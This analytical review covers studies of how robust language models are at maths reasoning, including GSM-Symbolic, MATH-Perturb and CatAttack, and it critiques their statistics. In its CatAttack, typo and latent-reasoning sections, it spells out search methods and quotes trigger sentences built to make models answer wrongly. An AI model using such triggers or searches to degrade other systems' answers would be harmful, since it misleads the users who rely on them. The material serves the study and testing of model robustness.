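In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made templates from 100 GSM8K problems, which need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. They generated 50 variants from each template and tested 25 models, from small open-weight ones to OpenAI's o1-preview. A program checked that each template gave the right answer for the original numbers. The researchers read ten variants per template and looked again at any question that fewer than two models had solved. Every prompt began with eight worked examples.

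Mirzadeh and colleagues arranged the 5,000 variants into 50 tests, each with one version of every problem. The gap between the best and worst test scores was more than 12 percentage points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was on the high side of the range. They suggested contamination as one explanation. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. They also hypothesised that the models imitate solution steps from their training data and can't reason logically.

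They also made the problems longer. In one, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs 6 + 25 = $31. An added clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which brings the bill to 6 + 7.50 + 10.50 = $24. Another clause gives a 25% discount on bills over $10, which leaves $18. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the models. Its last column comes from a separate test, in which the added clause did not change the correct answer.

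| Model | Original 100 | Variants | One clause added | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9B, instruction-tuned | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 81.1 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

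Accuracy fell faster with each added clause, which Mirzadeh and colleagues took as further evidence that the models don't reason formally. Gemma2-9B scored 84.4% with one clause removed, 79.1% with none removed or added, 68.1% with one added and 41.8% with two added. If every clause added one step with the same chance of error, each score would be the same fraction of the one before, but the fractions are 94%, 86% and 61%. However, a clause can add more than one step, as the researchers acknowledge, and it can add a new kind of step, such as a discount that applies only above a certain sum. The pattern also doesn't hold for o1-preview, which did about as well with two extra clauses as with none.

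Mirzadeh and colleagues doubted that more training data would help. They trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems with one added clause, and it improved slightly on such problems but got worse on problems with two. This only weakly supports a general conclusion, because they trained one small model on variants of only 50 templates. Moisio and colleagues trained small transformers on sentences and found that the variety of the training data mattered much more than the quantity.

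### The irrelevant-clause test

For the last column of the table, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a statement that sounds relevant but requires no calculation. In their best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of these are a bit smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. The rest of their working was correct, so they made the same type of mistake as a model that subtracts the red chairs in the library problem.

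All 25 models did worse on these problems. The paper's headline drop of "up to 65%" is for Phi-3-mini, which fell from 84% on the full GSM8K test to 18%. That is a loss of about 65 percentage points, or nearly four fifths of the problems it had solved. o1-preview lost about 17 points.

Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that the models had learned from problems in which every number matters and similar phrases did call for a subtraction. The researchers often saw models multiply when a problem contained the word "discount", whatever the context. In another problem, a shopper buys goods for $291 at today's prices, and the text mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90.

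Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether worked examples would help models solve problems that contain an irrelevant clause. They put eight solved variants of the same problem in the prompt, all without the clause, so that the model only had to copy the method with new numbers. Accuracy stayed about the same for most of the models tested this way, but a few that were weaker on ordinary problems improved a great deal. The researchers found this improvement notable but did not explain it.

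These drops are too large to be chance, but some of the added clauses are less clearly irrelevant than the small kiwis. One problem involves 10 loaves at $9 and 10 muffins at $3, and asks how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The listed answer, $60, ignores the donation. o1-preview and o1-mini subtracted the donated items and got $39. A person could easily read the "if" as an instruction to subtract them too, especially since school problems rarely contain unnecessary numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues report no human scores, whereas Jia and Liang had checked that their added sentences hardly misled people. The test therefore shows that the models of 2024 tended to use every number they were given, but part of the measured drop may come from ambiguous questions.

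The models tested are now outdated, but people still cite these results as a description of language models in general. This prompted *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong that applies the test to frontier models. Its author knew of no earlier follow-up that explicitly showed the claims to be out of date. The original figures already suggest that the weakness depended on the model. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and o1-preview all solved more than 90% of the ordinary variants, but with the irrelevant clause added they solved 54%, 63% and 77%.

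### Whether the fall on ordinary variants could be chance

Accuracy falls much less on ordinary variants, which have new names and numbers but no added clauses. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2025) argues that several of the reported effects were not statistically significant.

The spread between the 50 tests is no larger than one would expect from chance. If a model solves each of 100 questions with probability 0.79, independently of the others, its score will have a standard deviation of

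$$\sqrt{100\times0.79\times0.21}\approx4.1$$

points. Gemma2-9B averaged 79.1 with a standard deviation of only 3.0. A gap of 12 points between the best and worst of 50 such tests is therefore unremarkable.

Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the score on the 100 original problems as exact and tested whether the average over the 50 variant tests differed from it. The standard error of that average is about 0.4 points for Gemma2-9B, so a difference of one point would count as significant. But the original score comes from only 100 questions and could easily be 3 or 4 points too high or too low. Ivanova and colleagues proposed a test that allows for uncertainty in both scores. In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under that test's assumptions.

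They reject the assumptions, however. A pupil who has mastered primary-school maths but knows no secondary-school maths will score 10 out of 20 on every test with ten questions of each kind. Modelling each answer as a coin toss would wrongly predict a spread of scores. In the same way, Mirzadeh and colleagues argue, a model should solve either all or none of the versions of a problem that differ only in their names, depending on whether it understands the problem. Gemma2-9B solved some versions and failed others, even for problems it had solved in the original wording.

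This is a reasonable argument about consistency, and a model that solves a problem only when it contains certain names is unreliable regardless of the significance tests' results. But the argument doesn't show that the models did better on the published problems than on the variants. Contamination would produce that difference, and the significance tests check for it.

### A re-evaluation of 20 open-weight models

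Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the 25 models, which had 2 to 27 billion parameters. They left out the four OpenAI models because of the cost and practical difficulties, and one Microsoft model because they couldn't get it to run. They used the 100 original problems and the 5,000 ordinary variants, but not the problems with added clauses, so their results don't show how those clauses affect the models.

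Their analysis has to deal with the fact that the 51 versions of a problem are not 51 independent pieces of evidence. If the phone-call problem is hard for a model, the model will tend to fail on all of its versions. Długosz and colleagues therefore gave each problem a difficulty of its own. For a version of problem $i$ that the model solves with probability $p$, they assumed that

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=a+u_i+bV$$

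where $a$ reflects the model's general ability, $u_i$ makes problem $i$ easier or harder than average, and $V$ is 0 for the original and 1 for a variant. The number of interest is $b$, the shift that all variants share once the difficulty of each problem is taken out. Statisticians call $u_i$ a random effect, because the method treats the 100 difficulties as draws from a bell-shaped distribution, and call the whole thing a mixed model.

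To estimate the uncertainty in $b$, the researchers drew 100 problems at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and refitted the equation. They did this 2,000 times for each language model. They counted a result as significant if fewer than 2.5% of the estimates of $b$ fell on the opposite side of zero from the rest.

The shift was significant for 8 of the 20 models. It was largest for phi-2, an early Microsoft model, which solved 60% of the originals and 39.7% of the variants. Its odds of solving a variant were 0.23 times its odds of solving the original, so if it had an even chance of solving an original, it had about a 19% chance of solving the variant. With 20 tests at the 5% level, about one should be significant by chance. After a correction for this, only phi-2's shift remained significant.

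The other models may also have been affected. Nineteen of the 20 scored lower on the variants than on the originals, and a test with only 100 original problems can't reliably detect a small fall. For the largest model, Gemma2-27B, the data are consistent with anything from a sharp fall in the odds of success to a clear rise. But the agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they were all tested on the same 100 originals. If these happened to have easier numbers than the variants, every model would tend to do better on them.

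The original problems had smaller numbers. Długosz and colleagues compared the whole numbers in the two sets. At the size where the distributions differ most, the share of numbers up to that size is 12 percentage points lower in the variants. Mirzadeh and colleagues had noticed more three-digit results in the variants but judged that they made little difference, since models rarely miscalculate with such numbers. In Gemma2-9B's solutions, 98.9% of the equations were correct for GSM8K and 98.3% for the variants. If a problem takes four equations and all must be right, however, these rates would give correct calculations in 95.7% and 93.4% of problems. That difference would account for about two of the eight percentage points that this model lost.

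To test the effect of large numbers, Długosz and colleagues gave each question a score for its total load of digits,

$$\gamma=\sum_{n}\log_{10} n$$

where the sum covers the whole numbers that the question gives in digits. The library problem with 40, 15 and 6 has a load of about 3.6, and a variant with 140, 115 and 36 has about 5.8. They then added $\gamma$ to their equation, so that $b$ would reflect only the part of the fall that number size did not explain. For four of the eight models the fall was no longer significant.

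For some of these four, though, the estimate moved very little. The odds ratio for Gemma-2B rose from 0.42 to 0.49, which still indicates a large fall in performance and only just misses significance. For Phi-3.5-mini it rose from 0.33 to 0.59, so number size seems to explain a substantial part of that model's fall.

Długosz and colleagues also tried four other prompts on the eight models. One reworded the solutions in the worked examples, and another divided them into what is given, what to find, and the solution. The other two, again one simple and one structured, had the model write a short program, which a computer then ran. For five of the eight models, the fall was not significant under any of the four. This table gives the percentage of originals solved, followed by the percentage of variants, for some of the eight:

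| Model | Standard prompt | Reworded | Structured | Program | Structured program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60 / 40 | 45 / 37 | 63 / 46 | 63 / 67 | 66 / 64 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87 / 79 | 73 / 73 | 77 / 76 | 81 / 77 | 83 / 80 |
| Gemma2-9B | 69 / 61 | 67 / 61 | 72 / 71 | 68 / 66 | 68 / 68 |
| Mathstral-7B | 82 / 75 | 73 / 69 | 78 / 78 | 75 / 79 | 78 / 80 |
| Llama3-8B | 55 / 47 | 21 / 17 | 16 / 13 | 48 / 55 | 49 / 50 |

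The gap closed for different reasons in phi-2 and Llama3-8B. When phi-2 wrote programs, its accuracy on the variants rose from 40% to 67%. It could evidently set up many calculations that it could not carry out, which suggests that its problem was largely arithmetic. Llama3-8B did badly on everything with the two prose prompts, often leaving the answer empty, so the small gap there is not very informative.

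When the prompt was reworded, Phi-3.5-mini's score fell 14 points on the original problems but only about 7 on the variants. The standard prompt, which many researchers use with GSM8K, may have helped the model recall published solutions. A difference of this size on 100 problems could also be due to chance.

Długosz and colleagues found that learned patterns best explained the results for two models, Gemma2-9B and Mathstral-7B. Both models' performance fell significantly only with the standard prompt, and the size of the numbers did not explain the fall. The researchers present their explanations as hypotheses and can't rule out that the models are just sensitive to prompt format.

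Some of the 2024 scores look doubtful. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' results, Gemma-7B's score fell the most, from 50.0% on the originals to 25.6% on the variants. Długosz and colleagues measured 48.0% on the originals and 47.7% on the variants. The 2024 results list the same 25.6% for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-7B, and identical variant scores for several other pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, so some scores may have been mixed up. Llama3-8B, which appeared to gain 13.6 points on the variants in 2024, lost 7.6 in the new run. Długosz and colleagues suspect that model updates caused some of the differences between the two studies, since the first study did not record exact versions.

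The re-evaluation seriously weakens the claim that ordinary template variants reveal a lack of reasoning. Most of these models still seem to score slightly lower on the variants, plausibly because of larger numbers and some memorisation. The re-evaluation covers no models released after 2024.

### Small edits that call for a different method

A model that has memorised a method can still pass any test that the method solves. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) therefore wrote *MATH-Perturb*, which has two new versions of each of 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a benchmark drawn from American high-school competitions. One version can be solved in the same way as the original, while the other looks almost as similar but needs a different method. Twelve doctoral students with strong mathematical backgrounds wrote the edits, changing as few words as possible and making sure that every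 new answer differed from the old one. A second annotator checked each answer.

In one original problem, ten people sit around a table and three of them are chosen at random to give a presentation. The question is how likely the three are to be sitting next to each other. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 of them are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the edited version, the three speak in a set order, and the second speaker must be sitting next to both the first and the third. The three must still sit together, but the person in the middle must also speak second, which happens a third of the time, so the answer is 1/36.

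Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1/12 in one of its attempts. It correctly worked out that the three had to sit together, but then followed the original solution and failed to account for the order. It solved the problem in half of 20 attempts, and 30% of its mistakes were of this kind.

The 18 models that Huang and colleagues tested all did worse when the method changed. These are some of the results, in percent:

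| Model | Original | Same method | Different method |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

Most of the models lost little when the method stayed the same. The exception is MetaMath-13B, a model specialised in maths, whose scores show the pattern that memorised answers produce. The 279 problems come from both the public training set and the test set of MATH. MetaMath-13B solved 32% of the originals from the training set but only 5% of those from the test set. On the same-method versions it scored 7–8%, whichever set the original came from. o1-mini scored almost the same on both sets, so it is unlikely that the training problems were just easier.

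The fall in the last column doesn't measure memorisation, because the edited problems usually need a method that is harder as well as new. A student with no memory of the originals would also do worse on them. Annotators raised the degree of a polynomial, removed a symmetry that had simplified the problem, or made a number too large to try every case. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* also notes that these edits make the solution more complex.

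To separate the two causes, Huang and colleagues read 20 of the wrong solutions, all to problems that the model had solved in at least one of the easier versions. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorised methods. If the 40% is right, memorisation would explain roughly half of o1-mini's 16-point fall. However, the 40% represents only eight solutions, and the researchers had to judge why the model had gone wrong.

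Another of their examples is clearer. The original problem asks for all integers that satisfy an equation, and the edited one asks for the smallest integer that satisfies a similar equation. The correct answer is 10. In a quarter of its attempts, o1-mini gave both 10 and 13, as if the problem still asked for all solutions. It made no other mistakes on this problem, so the mathematics did not cause the errors.

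Models rarely reproduced the answer to the original problem. Among o1-mini's 60 wrong answers to the different-method problems, nine matched the original answer, and for most models the share of wrong answers that did so was below 10%. Huang and colleagues found only one case of a model repeating its whole response to the original. The models seem to have memorised how a certain type of problem is usually solved, which is harder to detect than a stored answer. This is not entirely a fault, since students learn standard methods too, but the models failed to check whether the method still fitted.

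Huang and colleagues also put the original problem and its solution in the prompt. This helped a great deal on the same-method versions, raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 58% to 83%. On the different-method versions, o1-mini's score did not change, because it solved 24 problems it had previously missed but failed 24 it had previously solved. The researchers conclude that the old solution supplies useful mathematics but also misleads. Some of the changes in o1-mini's results would have happened anyway, because its answers vary between attempts. It did slightly worse with an unrelated problem as the example than with the original, so the original solution probably did no harm on balance.

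### Changing the numbers automatically

People have to write templates and hard edits by hand, which limits these tests to a few hundred problems. Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, had a language model do most of the work. In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, which makes 48 + 24 = 72. The procedure for changing it has these steps:

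- A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, writes the solution as a formula, $x+x/d$, with $x=48$ and $d=2$. A program checks that the formula gives 72.
- The model lists which numbers may change and under what conditions, and proposes new ones, here $x=30$ and $d=5$.
- The program calculates the new answer, $30+30/5=36$.
- The model names the exact words to replace, such as "half as many" with "a fifth as many". The program makes the replacements and checks the result.

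The numbers stay small, so difficulty with large-number arithmetic should not explain a fall in accuracy. Barker and colleagues started from 1,885 GSM8K problems that GPT-OSS-120B had solved, and 732 variants passed all their checks. GPT-OSS-120B scored 87.8% on these variants, the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 80.6%, and Google's Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters) scored 74.2%. The researchers report falls of 12, 19 and 26 percentage points respectively. All three models scored between 96% and 100% on MAWPS and MultiArith, two sets of shorter and more uniform problems.

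The drops in accuracy on GSM8K are probably overstated for two of the models. Barker and colleagues measure them from 100%, but only GPT-OSS-120B had solved all the originals. Gemma 4 had solved 1,627 of the 2,000 problems in the first round. Even if all of these were among the 1,885, it would have started from 86%, so its drop on a typical selection would be at most 12 points instead of 26. For DeepSeek-R1, the same calculation gives at most 7 points instead of 19. The true drops could be larger only if the 732 problems were easier for these models than the rest.

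GPT-OSS-120B did start at 100%, but only because the researchers had selected the problems it got right. A model that solves 94% of problems, as this one did, will get some right by luck and may miss a few of the same problems on a second attempt. Running it again on the unchanged problems would have shown how many.

Faulty variants may also have contributed. A problem can state the same number twice, for example when chairs have "a capacity of two people each" and a later sentence refers to the two people on each chair. If the program changes only one of these numbers, the text no longer matches the calculated answer, and a model that reasons correctly will be marked wrong. The checks are meant to catch such cases, but they are mostly automatic. More than 90% of the candidates from MAWPS and MultiArith passed, compared with only 39% of those from GSM8K. Variants were therefore hardest to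 make for GSM8K, the only dataset on which accuracy fell substantially.

Barker and colleagues also warn that some reasoning models gave incomplete answers or answers that the scoring program could not read. Such answers could distort scores on the original problems as well as the variants. DeepSeek-R1 solved 88% of the original MAWPS problems but 97% of the variants, even though changing the numbers should not make the problems easier.

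## Adversarial text in the question and errors in the reasoning

Template variants and remapped numbers follow fixed rules, but researchers have also searched for text that makes a model fail when added to a question. The failures they find include mistakes the model would have made anyway, so the results are hard to interpret without a fair comparison. Other researchers have introduced mistakes into a model's chain of thought to test whether it detects them.

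### CatAttack's search for triggers

Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, looked for triggers, fixed pieces of text that raise error rates when added to many different problems. Reasoning models are slow and expensive to query thousands of times. The researchers therefore ran their search, CatAttack, on DeepSeek-V3, which answers without a long chain of thought, and then tried the results on DeepSeek-R1. For each maths problem, the search went through these steps:

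- GPT-4o adds some text before or after the problem and leaves the problem itself alone. It then criticises its own edit and revises it if the meaning has changed.
- DeepSeek-V3 answers the altered problem.
- Another language model compares this answer with the listed one.
- If V3 was right, GPT-4o sees the failed attempt and tries again, up to 20 times.

Rajeev and colleagues started with 2,000 problems and kept the 1,618 that V3 solved. The search made V3 fail on altered versions of 574 of them, and R1 also failed on 114 of these altered problems. Human reviewers found that only about 60% of those 114 problems kept their original meaning. In about 80% of the ones that did, R1's answer differed from the one the reviewers worked out themselves. That leaves roughly 55 genuine errors, or 3.4% of the 1,618 problems.

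Even these errors may not all be due to the added text. V3 had up to 20 chances to fail on each problem. If it had a 2% chance of error each time, whatever the text said, it would fail at least once on $1-0.98^{20}\approx33\%$ of the problems, close to the 35% on which the search succeeded. The researchers had checked that V3 could solve the original problems, but they don't report checking this for R1. The search is therefore better suited to finding candidate texts than to measuring how often they cause errors.

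From the successful edits, Rajeev and colleagues picked three that did not depend on the problem:

- "Remember, always save at least 20% of your earnings for future investments."
- "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives."
- "Could the answer possibly be around 175?"

The savings advice is irrelevant to most maths problems, but it can look relevant to some. In one example, Kim spends $25,000 to open a store, has expenses of $1,500 a month and recovers the cost in ten months. Her monthly revenue must be 2,500 + 1,500 = $4,000. With the advice added, V3 answered $4,625, which would be correct if Kim saved 20% of her profit and paid for the store with the rest (2,500/0.8 + 1,500 = 4,625). The model apparently treated the advice as a condition, much as models in the irrelevant-clause test subtracted the small kiwis.

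The question about 175 makes a false suggestion about the answer, so it isn't strictly a distractor. R1 correctly answered 61 when given the triangle problem alone. With the suggestion added, it made a mistake in the geometry, got 94 and found that this led to contradictions. It then settled on 175, reasoning that the problem suggested a number around there. This took 16,420 tokens, compared with 2,346 for the problem alone. The suggestion didn't obviously cause the mistake in the geometry, but it gave the model an answer to fall back on when its own working failed.

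In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) attacked nine reasoning models over several turns of conversation. They also found false hints effective, with misleading suggestions working on all nine models and social pressure only on some. Most of the reasoning models still resisted better than ordinary models did.

### Whether the triggers tripled the error rate

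Rajeev and colleagues tested the three triggers on 225 new problems. Without a trigger, R1 got 1.5% of its answers wrong. With the triggers, the figure was 4.5%, and this threefold rise became the paper's main result. But the 4.5% counts a problem as failed if R1 went wrong under any of the three triggers, so R1 had three chances to fail instead of one. Three independent attempts at the unaltered problem, each with a 1.5% chance of error, would produce at least one error with probability

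$$1-(1-0.015)^3\approx 4.4\%$$

The same calculation works for the other model in the test, a smaller one that developers trained on R1's outputs. Its error rate was about 2.8% without triggers and 8.0% when any of the three counted. Chance alone would give about 8.2%. The table shows error rates as multiples of each model's normal rate, and the last column is the result one would expect from three independent attempts with no trigger at all:

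| Model | Savings advice | Cats | "Around 175" | Any of the three | Three plain attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 1.94 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 2.83 | 2.9 |

This doesn't prove that the triggers had no effect. Attempts at the same problem are not independent, because a model's errors concentrate on the problems that are hard for it. R1's error rates under the three triggers add up to about 7%, yet the combined rate was 4.5%, so R1 must often have failed the same problem under more than one trigger. Its failures in three attempts without triggers would probably overlap in the same way, so it would fail fewer problems than the formula predicts. The fair comparison for R1 therefore lies between 1.5% and 4.4%, and the researchers could have found it by running the original problems three times.

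The results for single triggers avoid this difficulty but are much less striking. The paper's abstract says that the sentence about cats more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer, but in the table it has no effect on R1 and raises the smaller model's error rate by about a quarter. None of the six single-trigger figures is above 2.0, so the table would not support the claim even if the triggers were listed in a different order.

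The false hint doubled R1's error rate, which is the best evidence of a real effect. However, the rate rose only from 1.5% to 3% of 225 problems, or from between three and four problems to about seven, and Rajeev and colleagues give no margin of error. They also call the hint the most effective trigger for every model, although the savings advice did more damage to the smaller model.

News reports made the result sound stronger. The Decoder's *"Cat attack" on reasoning model shows how important context engineering is* opens by claiming that simple phrases like the one about cats can triple error rates. It later attributes the rise to the three triggers together, but does not mention that this gave the model three chances to fail.

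Rajeev and colleagues revised the paper in July 2025. That month, a Weights & Biases blog post, *Cats confuse reasoning LLM's?*, described a larger test on 1,000 GSM8K problems, in which some models became up to 700% more likely to answer wrongly. Such an increase is hard to interpret without the baseline error rate. A model that normally gets 0.5% of GSM8K wrong would still get 96% right if its error rate rose eightfold. The published code, Collinear AI's *CatAttack*, runs each trigger six times on 1,000 problems by default and reports accuracy with and without the trigger. This design is much sounder than the original, provided that readers look at the triggers one at a time.

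The triggers may also make models write longer responses. R1's response to an altered problem was more than 1.5 times as long as its response to the original in 28% of cases, and more than four times as long in about 5%. For OpenAI's o1, the figures were 26% and 1%. This comparison also lacks a control, which is needed because a reasoning model's responses to the same question can vary considerably in length.

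### Typing errors

An earlier search by Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, did include a control. The search allows only mistakes that people make on a keyboard: hitting a neighbouring key, doubling a letter, leaving one out, or adding a space. It uses the model's parameters to find the words that most influence the output, tries a batch of random typos in those words, and keeps the one that most raises the probability of the reply "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question." It repeats this process for each further typo.

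In one example, "year" became "yar" and "has" became "haas" in a problem about how many novels someone had written. The model then reversed the relation between this year's number and last year's, and its answer was wrong. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K in percent. For the last three models, Gan and colleagues reused typos that they had found by searching on Mistral-7B:

| Model | Original | Random typos | 4 searched typos | 8 searched typos |
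|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 43.7 | 39.2 | 27.1 | 19.2 |
| Gemma-7B | 39.9 | 40.3 | 29.8 | 23.1 |
| Vicuna-33B | 38.2 | 37.4 | 26.4 | 22.5 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 72 | – | 62 | 58 |
| GPT-4 | 88 | – | 84 | 81 |

Random typos did little harm, but four typos chosen by the search reduced Mistral-7B's correct answers by more than a third. This contrast is strong evidence that the search found real weaknesses, but it also means that the search results overstate how much ordinary users' typos would matter. The search most often added extra spaces, which a person would hardly notice. Gan and colleagues suspect that repeated spaces are rare in the training data.

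They attribute GPT-4's small losses to a human-like understanding of text. GPT-4 was more robust than GPT-3.5 to the same kind of typos, but a search run on GPT-4 itself might have found more damaging ones. Nobody outside OpenAI could run that search, because it requires the model's parameters. All of these models are now obsolete.

### Models that reason in hidden vectors

Written chains of thought can run to tens of thousands of tokens, so some researchers have built models that replace them with a few vectors, often about ten. The network computes each vector from the question $x$ and the vectors before it,

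$$h_i=f(x,h_1,\dots,h_{i-1})$$

and then writes its answer. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, tested whether such models are easier to mislead than models that write out their steps. For each question they searched for a prefix $c$ of three or five tokens that maximises

$$p_{\text{wrong}}(c,x)-p_{\text{right}}(c,x)$$

the probability of a chosen wrong answer minus the probability of the correct one. These are some of the results with five tokens, in percent correct before and after:

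| Model | Form of reasoning | GSM8K | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Written | 40.7 / 25.3 | 61.0 / 42.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Written | 77.3 / 61.4 | 98.0 / 95.0 |
| CODI | Hidden | 56.0 / 3.9 | 98.0 / 7.0 |
| SIM-CoT | Hidden | 42.7 / 0.9 | 93.0 / 1.3 |
| CoLaR | Hidden | 27.3 / 0.2 | 88.0 / 1.0 |
| RoT | Hidden | 24.3 / 4.2 | 58.0 / 3.7 |

CODI is built on the Llama model in the first row, so the base network does not explain the difference between the two. The search for an adversarial prefix may explain part of it. With CODI, the search can calculate directly how a change in the prefix affects a series of vectors and the answer that follows. This is probably much harder when the model first chooses hundreds of tokens, one after another. A low score after an optimised attack can therefore mean that the model is fragile or that the attack is easier to optimise against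 it.

Chen and colleagues ran a simpler test that avoids this problem. They put irrelevant sentences containing numbers, taken from a fixed list, before each question, and counted a question as solved only if the model was right with every sentence. Accuracy on this measure has to fall as the list grows, for the same reason that CatAttack's combined figure had to rise, but the researchers also tested prefixes of random tokens for comparison. Hidden-vector models lost accuracy much faster with the number sentences than with random tokens. The two kinds of prefix had similar effects on the two models that write out their steps.

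Numbers seem to be CODI's main weakness. When the search could use any token, about 70% of CODI's prefixes contained number tokens, compared with under 1% for Llama. In a separate run, optimised prefixes lowered CODI's accuracy on GSM8K from 56% to 8%, but only to 26% when the search could not use numbers. The 2024 models similarly tended to calculate with every number in a problem, but here the numbers need not be in a sensible sentence.

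Chen and colleagues also examined how the damage reaches the answer. They gave each model the original question together with the reasoning it had produced for the altered one, and the reverse. For comparison they included Qwen3-0.6B, which writes its steps as text. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K in percent:

| Model | Original question and reasoning | Original question, misled reasoning | Altered question, original reasoning | Altered question, misled reasoning |
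|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B (written) | 70.7 | 35.3 | 70.3 | 32.3 |
| CODI | 56.0 | 33.0 | 25.7 | 2.7 |
| CoLaR | 27.3 | 1.0 | 25.3 | 0.0 |
| RoT | 24.3 | 23.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

For Qwen3 and CoLaR, the answer follows the reasoning. Sound reasoning almost completely cancels the effect of the altered question, and misled reasoning ruins the answer even when the question is clean. By contrast, the hidden vectors that are meant to carry RoT's reasoning hardly affect the answer and hardly depend on the question. Its vectors for two different GSM8K questions have an average cosine similarity of 0.84, where 1 means they point in the same direction. RoT's accuracy evidently comes from something other than these vectors.

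Three models that reason about images in hidden vectors behaved much like RoT. One of them, LVR, answered 72% of the questions in a visual search test correctly, and its score stayed the same when Chen and colleagues replaced all its hidden vectors with zeros. Tiny changes to the pixels lowered its accuracy to 0.3%. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL, a model with written reasoning, also fell, from 42% to 9%, so hidden vectors are not the only source of weakness in image models.

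The experiments used small models and samples of 100 to 300 questions, and hidden-vector designs vary widely. Their results still suggest that a longer written chain of reasoning gives a model chances to correct a bad start, which a short series of hidden vectors doesn't necessarily do.

### Mistakes in a partial solution

Researchers can test this kind of correction by leaving the question as it is and planting a mistake in the steps. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models the beginning of a solution to a GSM8K problem and asked them to finish it. For each type of change, they compared a correct beginning with an altered one on 100 problems. The changes were:

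- A wrong calculation, such as 9 × 4 = 15.
- Different units, such as seconds in place of minutes.
- A false claim, added after the correct step, about what the problem's author thinks the result is.
- Missing steps, with the solution cut short by "Therefore, the answer is:".
- Extra remarks, such as the year in which somebody was born.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers with the correct beginning, followed by the percentage with the altered one:

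| Model | Wrong calculation | Different units | False claim | Missing steps | Extra remarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80 / 22 | 83 / 50 | 86 / 79 | 78 / 63 | 99 / 93 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95 / 39 | 85 / 74 | 95 / 88 | 91 / 91 | 95 / 97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 / 61 | 87 / 80 | 90 / 73 | 92 / 89 | 89 / 89 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98 / 73 | 97 / 77 | 97 / 99 | 97 / 97 | 100 / 96 |
| GPT 5.2 | 99 / 92 | 99 / 91 | 98 / 98 | 98 / 98 | 99 / 99 |
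| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98 / 99 | 100 / 98 | 99 / 100 | 98 / 98 | 98 / 99 |
| Average of all 13 | 96.4 / 78.4 | 94.8 / 86.2 | 96.4 / 93.5 | 95.2 / 93.0 | 97.8 / 97.4 |

Wrong calculations did by far the most damage to small models and little to large ones. In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, gets 42 more and gives half of the total away. The altered solution said that 42 + 14 = 54, and GPT-4o-mini took half of 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. It combined its own correct step with the previous one properly but did not check the previous one, so this sort of failure is different from an inability to combine familiar operations. A model asked to complete somebody's solution might also take the existing part as given, although a sensible person would correct an error as obvious as 9 × 4 = 15.

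A model can also succeed by solving the problem again instead of correcting the solution it was given. Gemini 3 Flash received a solution that gave 40 − 7 as $89. It called this a typo, reworked the whole problem from the question and got the right total. Mistral Large also started again, but did not mention the mistake. Both responses are sensible, but they are possible only because the problems are so short. The large models solve nearly all of them, and the solutions have only 3 to 10 steps, so starting again takes very little work. Aravindan and Kejriwal say it is unclear whether their findings hold for longer chains, where a model would have to locate the mistake.

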